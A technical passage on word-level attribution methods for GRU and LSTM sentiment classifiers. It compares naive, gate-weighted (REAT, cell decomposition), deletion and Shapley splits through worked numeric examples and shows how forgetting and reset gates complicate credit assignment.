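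Gates this close to 1 are plausible, at least at the start of training. *Slower is Better* describes initializing the forget gate's bias to the logarithm of a random number between 1 and T_max − 1, where T_max is a maximum length. The logistic function turns a bias of log n into a gate value of n/(n + 1). For a maximum of 160 words, the gates thus start between 0.5 and about 0.994, ignoring the influence of the words. Even a dimension with the highest of these gate values would keep only 37% of what it held after 159 steps. Training then changes the gates, and they vary from word to word.

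Longer texts also contain more words that can receive spurious scores. Since a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, the logit can't keep growing as the text gets longer. The naive shares can still be large at every step, and in a long text they increasingly cancel each other.

Murdoch and Szlam provide some evidence that text length matters. They built a simple classifier from the phrases that scored highest under each method. On Yelp reviews, taking the later forget gates into account raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 86.5%. On single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, accuracy fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.2%. They attribute the larger gap on Yelp to long documents having more opportunities for false positives. The datasets also differ in size, with 560,000 training texts for Yelp and 6,920 for the Treebank, so the comparison doesn't isolate the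 effect of length.

The error depends on the gate values as well as the length of the text. If a dimension's gate stays at 1, early evidence lasts to the end of any text, but a single gate value near 0 can erase all of it even in a three-word sentence.

### The running prediction

The naive split correctly measures how the prediction changed as the network read each word. Each word's share is the change in the running logit at that word, and in the GRU example the logit rose to 0.8 and then fell to 0.4 and 0.2. These shares don't show which words supplied the evidence in the final state.

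People who monitor a process often want to know how a prediction is changing. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient whose predicted probability of sepsis is 50%, which is an improvement if it was 90% before and a serious warning if it was 10%. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for datacenters, where an anomaly score of 0.80 could mean that a fault is getting worse, holding steady or clearing up. In genetics, *Deep Motif Dashboard* (2016) runs a recurrent network on longer and longer opening stretches of a DNA sequence to find the position where the network's decision flips.

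The running changes can also have a precise meaning when averaged over many examples. Frye and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each length of opening segment from the recordings of brain activity described earlier. The classifiers' accuracies closely matched the running totals of the time-ordered Shapley values. A time step's value therefore measures how much accuracy a model gains by waiting for that step. This result supports the idea behind the naive split more than the split itself, because the split treats absent steps differently.

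Methods designed to explain changes can also locate events well. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested their method, FIT, on simulated data in which the relevant measurement depended on a changing hidden state. FIT scored 0.80 at identifying the important measurements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the next best method scored 0.57. The test suits such a method because a measurement counted as important only at the moment the hidden state changed.

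But knowing when a prediction moved doesn't explain why it moved. Kim and colleagues prove that, for attribution methods that are linear and complete and use a fixed baseline, a change in prediction has three parts:

- the contributions of the newest inputs
- changes in the contributions of earlier inputs, which they call delayed effects
- the removal of the oldest inputs, as they drop out of the window of data that the model receives

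A recurrent network that processes a whole text has no such window, so only new contributions and delayed effects remain. In the GRU example, the first neutral token's share combines a new contribution of 0 with a delayed effect of −0.4, but the naive split gives only their sum. The running-prediction defense therefore justifies saying that the logit fell by 0.4 at this token, but not that the token was evidence against the class.

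In a text, FIT would not separate a word's own contribution from the fading of earlier evidence. It takes the total shift in the prediction at a time step and subtracts the shift that remains unexplained when only some of that step's measurements are known. This works for a patient with several readings per step, because one reading may explain the shift better than another. A text has only one word per step, so knowing the word leaves nothing unexplained, and FIT attributes the whole shift to it. The scores also would not show whether a word raised or lowered the probability of a particular class, because FIT measures the distance between two probability distributions.

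The timing of a change can also mislead. In *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2017) recorded an LSTM's prediction at every step as it read single heartbeats. The network began by predicting "normal", the most common class, and for the heartbeats they show, it switched to the correct class only at the very end. We would learn little about the shape of the heartbeat by attributing the switch to the last few samples. When they instead searched for the parts of the signal whose deletion most reduced the correct class's score, they found medically meaningful features, such as the spike from a pacemaker. They concluded that the running prediction shows when the network changes its answer, but not how much each step contributed.

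A good explanation of a change in prediction needs more than shares that sum to the change. Kim and colleagues' method, SWING, divides the change among the inputs so that the shares do sum to it, and they report that it outperforms existing methods. Rajkumar and colleagues used a version of SWING for datacenter monitoring. In a test on 50 temperature readings, they altered the inputs to see how the change in score responded. The results did not show that SWING was more faithful than the alternatives they tested.

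In LSTMs and GRUs, researchers can use the gate values to separate new content from fading content directly. Poerner and colleagues, for example, multiply the memory after each word by all the later forget or update gates to find how much of it survives to the last step.

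## Discounting each word by the gates that follow it

To separate what a word adds from what its gate removes, we can write each step of a gated network as a scaled copy of the old state plus new content:

```
h_t = α_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + write_t
```

The carried fraction α_t has one entry per dimension, and the write is h_t minus the old state scaled by α_t. If we know the carried fractions, we can follow each write to the end of the text and count only the part that reaches the classifier.

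### Unrolling the update rule

For a three-word text with h_0 = 0, substituting each state into the next gives:

```
h_1 = write_1
h_2 = α_2 ⊙ write_1 + write_2
h_3 = α_3 ⊙ α_2 ⊙ write_1 + α_3 ⊙ write_2 + write_3
```

In the last line, the carried fractions of all later steps multiply each word's write. With P_t standing for the product of these later fractions, the logit of a text of any length is:

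```
P_t = α_{t+1} ⊙ α_{t+2} ⊙ … ⊙ α_T                        (P_T = 1)
z_c = Σ_{t=1..T} W_c ( write_t ⊙ P_t )
    = Σ_{t=1..T} W_c ( (h_t − α_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) ⊙ P_t )
```

The gate-weighted split gives word t the term for step t. Du and colleagues proposed it in this general form and named it REAT, for Recurrent Attribution Method. They prefer the last line because it contains only hidden states and carried fractions, so it works even without an explicit formula for the write. The network already computes the states and gates when it reads the text. We can then compute the shares by starting at the last word with P_T = 1 and moving backward, multiplying by one more carried fraction at each word. Measuring deletion effects would require running the network again for every word.

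### The GRU

The GRU's state equation already has the required form. Its carried fraction is the update gate u_t and its write is (1 − u_t) ⊙ g_t, so the split involves no approximation. In the earlier example, "great" raised the state to 0.8 and two neutral tokens with update gates of 0.5 each halved it:

| Token | State after the token | Write | P_t | Naive share | Gate-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
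| great | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | +0.8 | 0.2 |
| neutral | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| neutral | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gate-weighted split also corrects the other GRU examples. When "good" followed "great" and lowered the state from 0.8 to 0.7, its naive share was −0.1. The new split gives "good" +0.3 and "great" +0.4. The neutral token and "tedious" each lowered the state from 0.8 to 0.4, so both had a naive share of −0.4. Now the neutral token gets 0 and "tedious" gets −0.2.

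Levy and colleagues point out that a GRU's memory is a weighted average of its past candidates. The weight of word t is (1 − u_t) ⊙ P_t, and the weights of all the words sum to 1 minus the product of all the update gates. The remaining weight is on the initial state, which is zero. Unlike naive shares, gate-weighted shares have a limit on their total size that doesn't depend on the length of the text. Since candidates lie between −1 and 1, the absolute values of the gate-weighted shares add up to at most the sum of the absolute entries of W_c.

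Poerner and colleagues had published an equivalent formula for the GRU a year before REAT. They define the "net load" of step t as the part of the running state that survives to the end, projected on the class, and score each word by the gain in net load:

```
net load of step t  =  W_c ( P_t ⊙ h_t )
share of word t     =  W_c ( P_t ⊙ h_t ) − W_c ( P_{t−1} ⊙ h_{t−1} )
```

Since P_{t−1} = α_t ⊙ P_t, this is the gate-weighted share with its terms rearranged. In the "great" example, the net load is 0.2 after every token, because 0.8 × 0.25, 0.4 × 0.5 and 0.2 × 1 are all 0.2. Unlike the running logit, the net load accounts for all later forgetting, so it changes only when a step writes something.

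A bidirectional GRU needs one split for each direction. For the backward half, the "later" steps are the words to the left. With primes marking the backward GRU's states and gates, and W_c divided into the parts that multiply each half, the share of word t is the sum of two terms:

```
forward:     W_c,fwd ( (h_t  − u_t  ⊙ h_{t−1})  ⊙ u_{t+1}  ⊙ … ⊙ u_T )
backward:    W_c,bwd ( (h'_t − u'_t ⊙ h'_{t+1}) ⊙ u'_{t−1} ⊙ … ⊙ u'_1 )
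```

Suppose every update gate is 0.9 in a text of 21 words. The forward half keeps only 12% of what the first word wrote, but the backward half keeps all of it. Both halves keep 35% of what the eleventh word wrote. Reading in both directions thus preserves more of the evidence at the two ends of a text than of the evidence in the middle.

### The LSTM's cell state

An LSTM's cell state also follows the rule exactly, with the forget gate as its carried fraction and i_t ⊙ g_t as its write. Let F_t be the product of the forget gates after step t. The cell state then unrolls into one piece per word:

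```
F_t = f_{t+1} ⊙ … ⊙ f_T                  (F_T = 1)
e_t = F_t ⊙ i_t ⊙ g_t
c_T = e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T
```

Murdoch and Szlam used this sum to account for later forgetting. Levy and colleagues call it an element-wise weighted sum because each candidate has a separate weight for every memory dimension. The weight is the input gate at that word multiplied by every later forget gate, so it can only shrink as the network processes more words. An LSTM's weights, unlike a GRU's, need not form an average, and their sum can be as large as the number of words.

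Levy and colleagues also tested how much of the LSTM's ability depends on this sum. When they replaced the candidate with a linear function of the current word alone, perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word) improved slightly on a standard language-modeling test, from 83.9 to 80.5. Removing the gates raised it to 140.9. The weighted sum therefore accounts for much of the network's performance, but the weights in the first version still depended on context because the gates still took the previous hidden state as input.

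If the output layer read the cell state directly, each word's share would simply be W_c e_t. But the classifier receives o_T ⊙ tanh(c_T), and the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and Szlam solve this by adding the pieces in reading order and giving each word the change in the tanh when its piece joins the sum:

```
share of word t = W_c ( o_T ⊙ ( tanh(e_1 + … + e_t) − tanh(e_1 + … + e_{t−1}) ) )
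                = W_c ( o_T ⊙ ( tanh(F_t ⊙ c_t) − tanh(F_{t−1} ⊙ c_{t−1}) ) )
```

The two lines are equal because the first t pieces add up to F_t ⊙ c_t, the part of the cell state after word t that survives to the end. They define the cell decomposition. Murdoch and Szlam's other method, the cell-difference score, has the same form without the factors F_t and F_{t−1}. In the earlier LSTM example, the cell-difference scores were 0.66 for "great" and −0.28 and −0.18 for the two neutral tokens. The pieces in that example are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the cell decomposition gives the words 0.20, 0 and 0.

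The order of the pieces affects the result, however. Suppose two words each contribute a piece of size 1, and the output gate and class weight are both 1:

```
first word:     tanh(1) − tanh(0) = 0.76
second word:    tanh(2) − tanh(1) = 0.20
```

These pieces already include all later forgetting, so both words contributed the same amount to the final memory. The first still gets nearly four times the credit because the tanh is steepest near zero. A word with a piece of −1 gets −0.76 at the start of a text but only −0.03 after praise whose pieces add up to 3. For small memories the order hardly matters, since the tanh is almost a straight line there. Two pieces of 0.1, for example, get 0.100 and 0.098.

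The network's final computation gives no reason to prefer the reading order, since addition gives the same c_T in any order. In their later method, Murdoch and colleagues average over all orders instead, because the quantities they add have no natural order.

### REAT's version for the LSTM

Du and colleagues apply their general rule to the LSTM's hidden state instead of its cell state. The hidden state doesn't follow the rule exactly, so they first drop the tanh and treat c_t as h_t divided by o_t, entry by entry. Substituting this into the cell update and multiplying by o_t gives the carried fraction:

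```
h_t / o_t ≈ f_t ⊙ h_{t−1} / o_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t
h_t       ≈ (f_t ⊙ o_t / o_{t−1}) ⊙ h_{t−1} + o_t ⊙ i_t ⊙ g_t
α_t       = f_t ⊙ o_t / o_{t−1}
```

(There is no gate o_0, but the first step doesn't need one because h_0 is zero.)

Du and colleagues' general rule requires α_t to lie between 0 and 1, but this α_t can be larger. For example, it is 9 when the forget gate is 1 and the output gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This "carried fraction" has the right effect here, even though it is greater than 1. If the cell state stays at 1, the hidden state rises from 0.076 to 0.685, exactly nine times its old value. The current word therefore gets 0, whereas the naive split would give it +0.61 for reopening the gate.

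The formula is more troublesome when the old output gate is close to 0. If that gate is 0.001 instead of 0.1, α_t is 900, and raising the gate to 0.002 cuts α_t to 450. If the computer rounds the gate to exactly 0, the division fails.

These extreme values cancel in the final shares. When we multiply consecutive carried fractions, each intermediate output gate appears once above the line and once below it, so the product after step t is F_t ⊙ o_T / o_t. Putting this into REAT's formula, with h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), gives:

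```
share of word t = W_c ( o_T ⊙ ( F_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) − F_{t−1} ⊙ tanh(c_{t−1}) ) )
```

Every factor inside the outer parentheses now lies between −1 and 1, and only the last output gate remains. Computing the shares this way avoids the instability.

In this form, REAT and Murdoch and Szlam's two methods differ only in how they treat the forget gates. The cell-difference score omits them, the cell decomposition applies them inside the tanh, and REAT applies them outside. For example, suppose "great" writes 2 to the cell and two neutral tokens each halve it, so the cell state goes from 2 to 1 to 0.5. The final output gate and the class weight are both 1.

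| Method | Quantity whose changes it assigns | great | neutral | neutral | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-difference score | tanh(c_t) | 0.96 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| Cell decomposition | tanh(F_t ⊙ c_t) | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| REAT | F_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The neutral tokens write nothing, but REAT assigns them almost half of the logit. Halving a cell state of 2 lowers its tanh from 0.96 to only 0.76, not to 0.48, and REAT credits the difference to the current token. Forgetting therefore gives neutral words credit with the same sign as the fading evidence, whereas the naive split gives them credit with the opposite sign. The error is small when the cell state is small. If "great" writes 0.8, REAT's shares are 0.17 for "great" and 0.02 and 0.01 for the neutral tokens.

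For an LSTM, the cell decomposition handles pure forgetting better than REAT does, but both methods still depend on reading order. If all the forget gates are 1, the three formulas become identical, and each assigns 0.76 to the first of two equal pieces of size 1 and 0.20 to the second.

### Any carried fraction gives a complete split

REAT's LSTM shares sum exactly to the logit even though Du and colleagues derived α_t by dropping the tanh. The reason is that completeness doesn't depend on α_t at all. For any numbers whatever in place of the carried fractions, P_{t−1} = α_t ⊙ P_t by definition, so each term is a difference between two neighbors in a sequence:

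```
(h_t − α_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) ⊙ P_t = P_t ⊙ h_t − P_{t−1} ⊙ h_{t−1}

Σ_{t=1..T} ( P_t ⊙ h_t − P_{t−1} ⊙ h_{t−1} ) = P_T ⊙ h_T − P_0 ⊙ h_0 = h_T
```

The intermediate terms cancel, and because P_T is 1 and h_0 is 0, the sum equals h_T. Multiplying by W_c gives z_c. The proof doesn't use the network's update rule or require α_t to lie between 0 and 1.

The GRU example, with states of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, shows how different the resulting splits can be:

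| α at every step | great | neutral | neutral | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | −2.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 (naive split) | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 (the network's own gates) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With α = 1, earlier words are not discounted and we get the naive split. If α is 0, nothing carries over from one step to the next, so the last word gets the whole logit. The row for 0.25 is perhaps the most misleading, because its moderate positive shares look reasonable even though two of the three tokens contributed nothing.

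We can even choose the shares first and then find carried fractions that produce them. In one dimension with a class weight of 1, let s_t be the total of the desired shares through word t. If no state h_t or running total s_t is zero, setting P_t = s_t / h_t, and so α_t = P_{t−1} / P_t, gives exactly those shares. For example, carried fractions of 1 at the second token and 125 at the third give the three tokens shares of 100, −50 and −49.8.

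*Input Switched Affine Networks* calls Murdoch and Szlam's decomposition into telescoping sums "exact, but not unique". It adds that Murdoch and Szlam justify their choice by the performance of the classification rules they extracted with it. Rule performance is a different kind of evidence from completeness, since a bad split would probably yield bad rules.

The same ambiguity affects methods that compare two runs of a network. *DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for language models, encounters it in a recurrent memory that multiplies its old state by a gate. Suppose the gate is 0.5 and the old state is 1 in the first run, and the gate is 1 and the old state is 2 in the second. The product rises from 0.5 to 2, a change of 1.5. If we count the change in the state first, with the gate still at 0.5, the state accounts for 0.5 of the change and the gate for 1. If we count the gate first,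 the state accounts for 1 and the gate for 0.5. Both splits add up to exactly 1.5, and *DeltaTrace* averages them.

A complete split can also give credit to inputs that have no effect. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) studied a recurrent video classifier in *READ*. The model rescales its final vector to remove differences in length before applying its output weights, so a piece of video that only lengthens the vector leaves the logit unchanged. Projecting each piece's contribution onto the output weights gives shares that add up exactly to the logit, but such a piece still gets credit. In the predictions they examined, the component of the output direction that causes this false credit made up 32% to 44% of the whole.

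Completeness is still useful in other ways. In *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to explain networks that store histories of interactions, such as those between users of a social network, in LSTM or GRU memories. Because the contributions of all past events sum to the logits, they can calculate how the predicted probabilities depend on a subset of the events and choose the most important subset. They test the faithfulness of the resulting explanations separately, on nine datasets.

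The choice of α has to be justified by how the network updates its state. Suppose we erase one word's write in a GRU but hold every gate and every other write fixed. The later update gates would have scaled that write by P_t, so the logit changes by exactly the word's gate-weighted share. In the example, erasing the 0.8 that "great" wrote lowers the logit from 0.2 to 0. Among the splits in the table, only α = 0.5 gives "great" a share of 0.2.

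No complete split can pass this test in general for the LSTM, because the LSTM applies the tanh after the sum. With two pieces of size 1, erasing either one lowers the output from 0.96 to 0.76, so each has an effect of 0.20 and the two effects add up to 0.40 rather than 0.96.

Holding the gates and writes fixed is a simplification. Du and colleagues denote the new evidence at step t as g(x_t), as if it depended only on the current word, but a GRU's candidate also depends on the old state. Deleting a word can therefore change the writes at later words, so the actual effect of deleting it can differ from its gate-weighted share even though the unrolling is exact.

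### Phrase scores are sums of word scores

Du and colleagues also give a formula for the score of a phrase from word q to word r. It takes the state at the end of the phrase, subtracts what the gates have carried over from before the phrase, and discounts the result by the later gates:

```
phrase score = W_c ( (h_r − α_q ⊙ … ⊙ α_r ⊙ h_{q−1}) ⊙ P_r )
             = W_c ( P_r ⊙ h_r − P_{q−1} ⊙ h_{q−1} )
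```

If we instead add up the individual shares of words q to r, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the same expression, so the phrase score is exactly the sum of its word scores. This holds for every choice of α and for both halves of a bidirectional GRU, and so for all three architectures for which Du and colleagues give formulas.

They present phrase scores as more than this. In their introduction, they argue that word-level methods may correctly mark "dislike" as negative in "I do not dislike cabin cruisers" but can't capture that "not" reverses it, making "not dislike" positive. They also suggest that competing methods score sentences less well partly because of having to add up word scores. REAT also adds up word scores, so its better results in their experiment must come from its word shares.

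One of their examples is a review that concedes that the film's story is original but complains that it "does n't serve up lots of laughs". An LSTM classified the review as negative with 99.46% confidence. REAT gave "does" a share against this prediction and "does n't serve up" a large score in its favor. This only means that the shares of "n't", "serve" and "up" together outweigh the share of "does" by a large margin. The scores could be the same if each of those three words supported the prediction independently.

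A small GRU example shows which word is credited with the effect of a negation. Let the class be "positive", the class weight 1, and the update gates 0.5. Suppose "dislike" writes −0.4 alone but +0.4 after "not", because the candidate state depends on the earlier word. "Not" writes −0.2.

| Text | Final state | Share of "not" | Share of "dislike" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.2 | −0.2 | |
| dislike | −0.4 | | −0.4 |
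| not dislike | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

The phrase score of 0.3 correctly describes the overall effect of "not dislike" because the reversal happened inside the phrase. In this sense, REAT's phrase scores reflect negation. But the word scores are mildly negative for "not" and positive for "dislike", and the phrase score adds no information to them. A reader could not tell from these numbers that one word had reversed the other.

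For "dislike" to count as negative and "not dislike" as positive, as in Du and colleagues' description, "not" would need a positive share larger than the negative share of "dislike". In one dimension, later gates between 0 and 1 can only shrink what "not" added to the state, so its share would have to be strongly positive from the start. With several dimensions, later gates can also shrink some dimensions more than others. If "not" adds (0.5, −0.5) and both class weights are 1, its initial effect on the logit is 0. If the gates at "dislike" are 0.9 and 0.1, the share of "not" becomes 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. A network could implement negation this way, but the phrase score would still be the sum of the two shares.

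To detect how words combine, a method needs a phrase score that can differ from the sum of the scores for the phrase's parts. Murdoch and colleagues measure negation by subtracting the scores of the negation word and of the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. The result is always zero for a method that adds up word scores to get phrase scores. They had computed the cell decomposition's phrase scores this way, so they left it out of their negation test.

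*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) requires explanations of phrases to be non-additive. It defines the effect of combining two phrases as the importance of the combination minus the importance of each phrase on its own. In the example above, this is 0.3 − (−0.2 − 0.4) = 0.9, a strong positive interaction. Subtracting the two words' shares within "not dislike" instead gives 0.3 − (−0.1 + 0.4) = 0, because the share of "dislike" already includes the effect of "not".

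Jin and colleagues therefore also require that a phrase's importance not depend on the words around it. They estimate this importance by sampling different surrounding words and averaging the change in the model's output when they mask the phrase. REAT does not meet this requirement either, because what each word writes to the state can depend on the state before it, and the word's share depends on the gates after it.

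## What the reset gate hides, and who is credited for forgetting

The gate-weighted split can still credit the wrong word, for two reasons. What the network writes to its state at one word can include information from earlier words, because the candidate state depends on the old state. The split also treats the gate values as constants, so a word that changes the prediction only by erasing earlier evidence gets no credit.

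### Old content in a new write

In a GRU, the old state reaches the new one by two routes:

```
h_t = u_t ⊙ h_{t−1}                                              direct
    + (1 − u_t) ⊙ tanh(W_gx x_t + r_t ⊙ (W_gh h_{t−1}) + b_g)    through the candidate
```

The update gate scales how much of the old state passes directly into the new state, and the reset gate scales how much the old state affects the candidate. The gate-weighted split counts the whole candidate term as the current word's contribution, including any old content in it.

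The error is easy to see in an extreme one-dimensional case with a class weight of 1. The first word raises the state to 0.8. The second word is empty, so its word vector is 0. The recurrent weight W_gh is 2, the candidate has no bias, and an update gate of 0 closes the direct route. Real gates only come close to 0 and 1. If the reset gate is 1, the new state is tanh(2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.92.

The gate-weighted split multiplies the first word's write by the update gate of 0, so it gives the first word nothing and the empty word all 0.92. Yet without the first word, the candidate would be tanh(0) and the final state would be 0. The naive split gives the two words 0.80 and 0.12, which is much closer to the truth. Changing only the reset gate gives:

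| Reset gate | Final state | Naive shares | Gate-weighted shares | Deletion effect of the first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.80, 0.12 | 0, 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.80, −0.14 | 0, 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.80, −0.80 | 0, 0 | 0 |

When the reset gate is 0, the gate-weighted split is right about the first word and the naive split is badly wrong. When the reset gate is 1, the gate-weighted split does worse than the naive one. The two gates cause different errors, and the discount P_t corrects only for the update gate's. P_t does not include the reset gate's value, so the first word's gate-weighted share is 0 in every row, even though its effect ranges from 0 to 0.92.

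A high update gate limits the error at any one step, because a write can't be larger than 1 − u_t, but small errors add up over many steps. Suppose that ten empty words follow the first, each with an update gate of 0.9 and a reset gate of 1. Each candidate renews the old content, so the state rises slowly from 0.8 to 0.89. The gate-weighted split assigns only 0.28 to the first word and a total of 0.61 to the ten empty words, although the state would be 0 without the first word. The naive split assigns 0.80 to the first word.

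The error probably varies in size between dimensions. Cho and colleagues expected units that track short-term dependencies to have frequently active reset gates, and units that track longer ones to have mostly active update gates. In a short-term unit with a low update gate, the candidate supplies most of the state, so what the candidate took from earlier words matters more.

Setting the carried fraction α_2 to 0.92/0.8 = 1.15 would repair the two-word example by crediting everything to the first word, but only because the second word is empty. If the second word supplied an input of 1.0, the candidate would be tanh(2.6) = 0.99. The old content alone would produce 0.92 and the new word alone 0.76. These add up to 1.68, so we would need another principle to divide the 0.99 between them.

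The LSTM has the same problem even though it has no reset gate, because the old hidden state always enters its candidate. Chung and colleagues note that an LSTM has no separate control over how much past information goes into the new content. The input gate can block the candidate, but it blocks the current word's content along with the old. If the forget gate is 0, the input gate 1, the recurrent weight 2 and the old hidden state 0.8, an empty word again writes 0.92, and the cell decomposition credits that word with all of the new memory.

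Some evidence suggests that LSTMs don't depend much on this route. Levy and colleagues tested LSTMs whose candidate ignores the old state, and these also worked well outside language modeling. The scores of two question-answering systems, a parser and a translation system each changed by at most one point. However, these networks were trained without the recurrent candidate, so an ordinary LSTM may still use it. The experiment also didn't include GRUs.

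Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, avoid the problem by assuming that the candidate depends only on the current input. Their analysis of how credit passes back through the cell state then gives the same product of forget gates as the gate-weighted split. They also propose building LSTMs with this restriction, so that credit for new content goes only to the word at that step.

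### Forgetting caused by a word

We can isolate forgetting in a one-dimensional GRU that reads "fun but tedious" by treating each candidate as the current word's own content. "Fun" raises the state to 0.8. "But" has an update gate of 0.1 and a candidate of 0, so it removes nine tenths of the state and adds nothing. "Tedious" has an update gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −0.6, so it halves the remaining 0.08 and adds −0.3. The final state is 0.04 − 0.30 = −0.26.

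| Word | State after the word | Naive share | Gate-weighted share | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fun | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| but | 0.08 | −0.72 | 0 | −0.36 |
| tedious | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.34 |
| Sum | | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.66 |

Each deletion effect in the last column comes from leaving out one step while keeping the gates and candidates of the other steps unchanged.

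The naive share of "but" is −0.72 because the running logit fell by that much when the network read it. Its deletion effect is only half as large, because "tedious" would have halved the positive evidence anyway. Without "but", the final state would be 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. The gate-weighted split instead measures how much of each word's content remains in the final state. "But" added no content, so its share is (1 − 0.1) × 0 = 0. Its gate appears only as a multiplier in the share of "fun", which is 0.04 but would have been 0.40 if the gate had kept everything.

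A heat map of the gate-weighted shares would show a faint "fun", a blank "but" and a negative "tedious". A reader could not tell whether "fun" was weak evidence from the start or "but" erased it.

Du and colleagues applied REAT to a longer sentence of this kind, "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious". Their GRU classified it as positive with 51.6% confidence, and their LSTM did so with 96.2%. Their bidirectional GRU classified it as negative with 62.7% confidence. In the GRU, the shares of "fun" and "tedious" were nearly equal in size. If "but" had weakened the evidence from "fun", the share of "fun" would already include that loss, so the heat map alone can't show what "but" did.

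In the earlier example of "great" and two neutral tokens, each neutral token halved the state. Leaving one out would raise the final logit from 0.2 to 0.4, so each has a deletion effect of −0.2. By this measure, the negative sign of their naive shares is correct.

### A time step's share and a word's share

Whether a word is responsible for the forgetting at its step depends on how the network computed the gate. Before applying σ, the network adds a term from the current word, a term from the old state and a bias. Suppose that the old state's term is 0. In one network, the bias is 2.2 and "but" contributes −4.4. In another, the bias is −2.2 and "but" contributes 0. Both networks have a gate of σ(−2.2) = 0.1 at "but", so every number in the table above is the same for both. They differ if we replace "but" with a zero vector while its candidate stays at 0:

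| | Gate with a zero vector | Final state with a zero vector | Effect of the extra step | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "But" closes the gate | 0.9 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| The bias closes the gate | 0.1 | −0.26 | −0.36 | 0 |

Without a step for "but", the final state is 0.10. In the first network, adding an empty step lowers this to 0.06, and putting "but" in that step lowers it further to −0.26. In the second network, the empty step alone causes the entire drop, and any other word that contributes zero to the gate would have erased just as much.

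The old state can also close a gate. A network might learn to clear a dimension whenever its value is high, so an earlier word that raised the value would help cause its erasure. Murdoch and colleagues point out that multiplying a gate by a candidate mixes the current word's influence with that of the earlier context.

The naive and gate-weighted splits therefore measure how much each time step contributes to the prediction. Treating this as the word's contribution assumes that the word read at a step causes everything that happens there. That assumption fails in the reset-gate example, where the second word has a zero vector, so all of the 0.92 credited to it comes from the old state and the network's biases.

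Running the network again without the word doesn't fully settle the matter, because later gates and candidates change too. Without "but", for instance, "tedious" would follow a state of 0.8 instead of 0.08 and might write a different value. Bastings and Filippova's warning about unfamiliar inputs also applies. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained small LSTMs to subtract one number in a sequence from another, then measured the effect of setting each input to zero. On average, only 25% of the total effect, ignoring signs, fell on the two numbers that determined the answer. They suspect that setting inputs to zero disrupted the networks because every training sequence had contained two relevant numbers.

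### Why joint effects need a rule

The surviving contribution of "fun" is a product of three numbers, 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, and each comes from a different step. This leads to an argument that no update equation can determine the words' shares by itself:

1. The final state contains products of gates and content from different steps, which depend at least partly on different words.
2. In a product, the effect of each factor depends on the others. Lowering the gate at "but" from 1 to 0.1 lowers the final state by 0.36 after "fun", but has no effect if the old state is 0.
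3. A complete split with one number per word has no separate entry for an effect that several words produce together. It must divide the effect among them or assign it to one of them.
4. The update equations give the value of the product, but not how to divide it.
5. A complete per-word split therefore needs a rule that the equations do not supply.

The first premise fails if the gates are the same for every input, since they are then part of the network's fixed machinery. We can avoid the third by giving up completeness, as deletion effects do, or by reporting interactions separately, as Jin and colleagues do. The fourth is easiest to check by trying different rules. "Fun" wrote 0.80, of which later gates removed 0.76: 0.72 at "but" and 0.04 at "tedious". Every row below uses the same gates and candidates and adds up to −0.26:

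| Rule | fun | but | tedious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each loss to the step that removed the content (naive split) | 0.80 | −0.72 | −0.34 |
| Charge each loss to the word that wrote the content (gate-weighted split) | 0.04 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Charge half of each loss to each of them | 0.42 | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| Average each step's effect over all orders of adding the steps (Shapley values) | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.38 |

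The last row differs from the third because it also counts what would have happened in other combinations. For example, "tedious" would have removed 0.40 of the evidence from "fun" if "but" had not come first.

General principles don't settle the choice, because they lead to different rules too. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) compares Shapley values with Integrated Gradients on the function x_1^100 · x_2, with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of 0. Shapley values divide the output equally, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to x_1. The paper argues that the second result is more sensible because it reflects the form of the function. This doesn't help much with a gate, because in a product of one gate and one piece of content both exponents are 1, so both methods give each factor half.

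Even this equal division depends on treating 0 as the baseline for the gate, and it isn't obvious what an absent gate would be. With an old state of 0.8, we can compare the actual gate of 0.1 at "but" with three possible baselines:

```
gate 0   (everything forgotten):    (0.1 − 0)   × 0.8 = +0.08
gate 0.5 (σ of a zero input):       (0.1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = −0.32
gate 1   (everything kept):         (0.1 − 1)   × 0.8 = −0.72
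```

At "but", the gate keeps a tenth of the positive evidence and discards the other nine tenths, so the word's contribution is positive when compared with a closed gate and negative when compared with an open one. Giving gates a share of the prediction requires choosing what to compare them with, and that choice can reverse the sign of the share.

### Should gates get any credit?

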